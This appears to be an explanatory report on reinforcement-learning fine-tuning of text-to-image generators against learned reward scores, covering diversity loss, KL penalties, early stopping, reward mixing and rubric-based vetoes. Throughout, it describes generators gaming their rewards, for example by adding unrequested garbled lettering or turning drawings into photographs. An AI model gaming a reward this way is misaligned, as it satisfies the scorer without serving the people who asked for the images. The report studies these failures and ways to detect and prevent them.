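Diversity fell most with a single reward. With two rewards, the images stayed varied mainly in the qualities those rewards measured. When images were selected using PickScore and ImageReward, variation in the aesthetic score collapsed almost as much as it did with one reward.

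FID measures distance from real photographs, so a rise in FID doesn't prove that people would like the images less. Selecting for any preference, even a perfectly measured one, moves a generator away from the average photograph. But together with the loss of diversity, the rise suggests that a single fixed score is a poor filter to use repeatedly.

How much it helps to use several rewards also depends on how different they are. In a simulation with two preferred regions, Falahati and colleagues found that the generator kept both when the regions were far apart but merged them into a compromise when they were close. Two prompt banks built on the same CLIP model, such as "beautiful" against "ugly" and "good" against "bad", may favour nearly the same images and so protect little better than one.

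### What this implies for a bank score

In these studies, only the results in Ba and colleagues' table came from using plain CLIP alone as the reward, and it measured how well images fit the user's own prompt. HPS v2, PickScore and ImageReward are preference-tuned models, and the aesthetic predictor was trained on people's ratings. The reward for written words didn't involve CLIP. None of the studies optimised images for a bank of quality prompts.

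The preference-tuned models were trained on many human choices between generated images, and they predict new choices better than CLIP does. If they still fail under optimisation, there is no obvious reason to expect an untuned prompt bank to do better. Ba and colleagues similarly call scorers that predict human choices less accurately "weak" and expect optimisation to exploit them sooner. In their test, CLIP predicted 60.3% of choices and HPS 72.9%, compared with 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP. The last two figures may be too high, because part of the test data comes from a set in which the researchers had assumed the newest images were best.

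A prompt bank may not produce the same failures as HPS v2. HPS v2 may push images towards saturated colours because the people whose choices it was trained on liked vivid pictures. A bank would favour whatever web captions associate with its words, which could be sunsets, studio portraits or the word "beautiful" written in the image.

The aesthetic predictor is the closest comparison, because it also scores images without using the request. It scored the clean image higher in only 42% of pairs, and it gave a high score to an image that was supposed to show a fly but didn't. These results are good reasons to test a bank for artifacts and missing content before training on it.

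There is limited evidence that optimising for the score works well. Google DeepMind's agents didn't exploit their CLIP reward, but their environment restricted the images they could produce. Reinforcement learning on TextNorm made images match the request better but look worse.

### Staying close to the original generator

A common defence is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Training then maximises

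average reward − β · KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

The best solution gives each image a probability proportional to p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). This has the same form as the retraining formula, with β = 1/t, so each round of retraining has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

One advantage of a bank score here is that it can't exceed 1. At a given β, training can therefore raise the odds of one image over another by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 7 for β = 0.5 and 22,000 for β = 0.1. The raw gap has no such limit in practice. A bank score's gradients also vanish as it saturates, which has a similar effect because there is little to gain from pushing a good score higher.

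However, the right β differs between tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev to write words, a value of 6 made the text score rise quickly and the corrected score collapse, while 12 kept both stable. When they trained it on objects and their attributes, 6 worked better than 12, and 4 led to collapse. They suggest that the second task needs larger changes to the picture. A strong penalty prevents useful changes as well as harmful ones, so a researcher has to try several values and judge the images each time.

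### Stopping early

Early stopping requires no change to the reward. In Ba and colleagues' run, stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half of the total gain in CLIP score with almost no loss on the two preference scorers. Flow-GRPO's corrected score on the object task peaked after about 100 GPU hours, but the reward kept rising well past that point.

The researcher can't find the right moment to stop from the reward, because it keeps rising, so someone has to check the images or another measure at regular intervals. Stopping early also gives up any real improvement that would have come later, and sometimes there is no good moment to stop. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, on PickScore alone. Their automatic judge preferred the original model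 to every checkpoint, including the first, at step 30.

### Mixing rewards

A second reward can make up for a weakness in the first. On the larger Janus-Pro, HPS v2 alone lowered the overall WISE score from 0.469 to 0.451, and adding the object detector raised it to 0.516. But the images were still oversaturated, and the structural faults remained because neither reward penalised them.

Adding rewards doesn't guarantee a better result. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev for comparison, using an existing recipe that combined PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIPScore, and added rewards for objects and written text at some stages. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the main judge, the trained model won only 29% of comparisons with the original. Plain CLIP was only one of the rewards, so the result doesn't show which one was responsible.

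A weighted sum lets a large gain on one reward offset a loss on another. Prompts also differ in the highest reward they can reach, according to Ba and colleagues, so a single target for every prompt will be too high for some of them, even with a good image. Their method instead generates several images for each prompt and uses as the target those that no other image beats on every reward. People preferred its results in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17.1% of its images improved on all four rewards, which an average would have hidden. The method also needs extra images for every prompt and a multimodal model to detect rewards that have started to fail.

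### A separate encoder for evaluation

A researcher can train the generator on one scorer and evaluate it with another, which takes only one more model and no new labels. This works only if the second scorer doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

In Ba and colleagues' CLIP run, ICT rose by 6.16% along with CLIP, but HPS and HP fell. A researcher who checked only ICT would have seen steady progress. ICT and CLIP both measure fit to the prompt, so ICT can't detect damage to other qualities. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS v2, the aesthetic score also rose, but PickScore did not improve consistently.

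Switching from one OpenCLIP checkpoint to another is therefore a weak test of a bank score, because the models were trained on similar web captions and the prompts would be the same. A multimodal model that answers questions about artifacts and missing objects would be more independent. As far as possible, it should not be used for training decisions, because choosing the best of many checkpoints by its score also mildly optimises for that score.

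### Rubric checks on a frontier generator

In work published in October 2026, Ban and colleagues combined a preference reward with lists of explicit questions. They first trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from two unnamed generators. Optimising FLUX.2-dev for this reward alone gave a win rate of at most 50.7% against the original model. Aesthetic quality did not fall, but the images increasingly left out things the prompt asked for.

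They then added two kinds of checks. For each of 10,000 training prompts, a language model wrote an average of 18 yes-or-no questions about the requested content, such as whether a logo is round. For prompts that call for strict adherence, it also wrote questions about unwanted additions. Another multimodal model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered the questions during training, and the share of "yes" answers became a reward. With both kinds of checks, the win rate rose to 64.2%.

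An inspection of 205 failures found two remaining exploits. The generator added garbled lettering that no one had requested, and it turned drawings and other styles into photographs. Ban and colleagues wrote a detector for each and used it as a veto. If z is the preference reward, measured relative to the average image, and f is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, then

new reward = z − f · max(z, 0)

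The veto removes any positive preference reward from an image with the exploit, but gives nothing extra to an image without it. Rewarding images for passing the detector worked much worse, with a win rate of 52.6% compared with 63.5% for the veto. With PickScore as the preference reward, the win rates were 41.9% and 57.1% respectively.

The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, which was 63.5% with them and 64.2% without. They changed which comparisons the generator won, with more wins for clean text and faithfulness. Averaging the weights of the two trained models gave a win rate of 66.0%.

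People's votes in blind comparisons on Arena confirmed the improvement. The averaged model was rated 1,202 and the original FLUX.2-dev 1,133, a 69-point lead that corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The researchers also trained a second generator, Ideogram-4, without vetoes. Its rating rose from 1,204 to 1,224, with a margin of error of 13 points on the new rating. Several of the researchers work for Arena. The votes used for training also came from Arena, so part of the gain may reflect the tastes of its users.

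The method takes a lot of compute. Training used 32 GPUs for FLUX.2-dev and 64 for Ideogram-4, and the 27-billion-parameter judge had to check each image against its list of questions. The method also used millions of votes, although a smaller version with 1,000 prompts and the public PickScore still reached 61.5%. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and no one audited the questions about requested content. The detectors also cover only exploits that someone has already noticed.

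The simple approach of adding "a photo with garbled text" to the unwanted side of a prompt bank resembles the version that rewarded images for passing the detector, because the softmax score keeps rising as an image moves away from an unwanted prompt. A separate check that cancels the bank score when it finds garbled text would be closer to the veto that worked.
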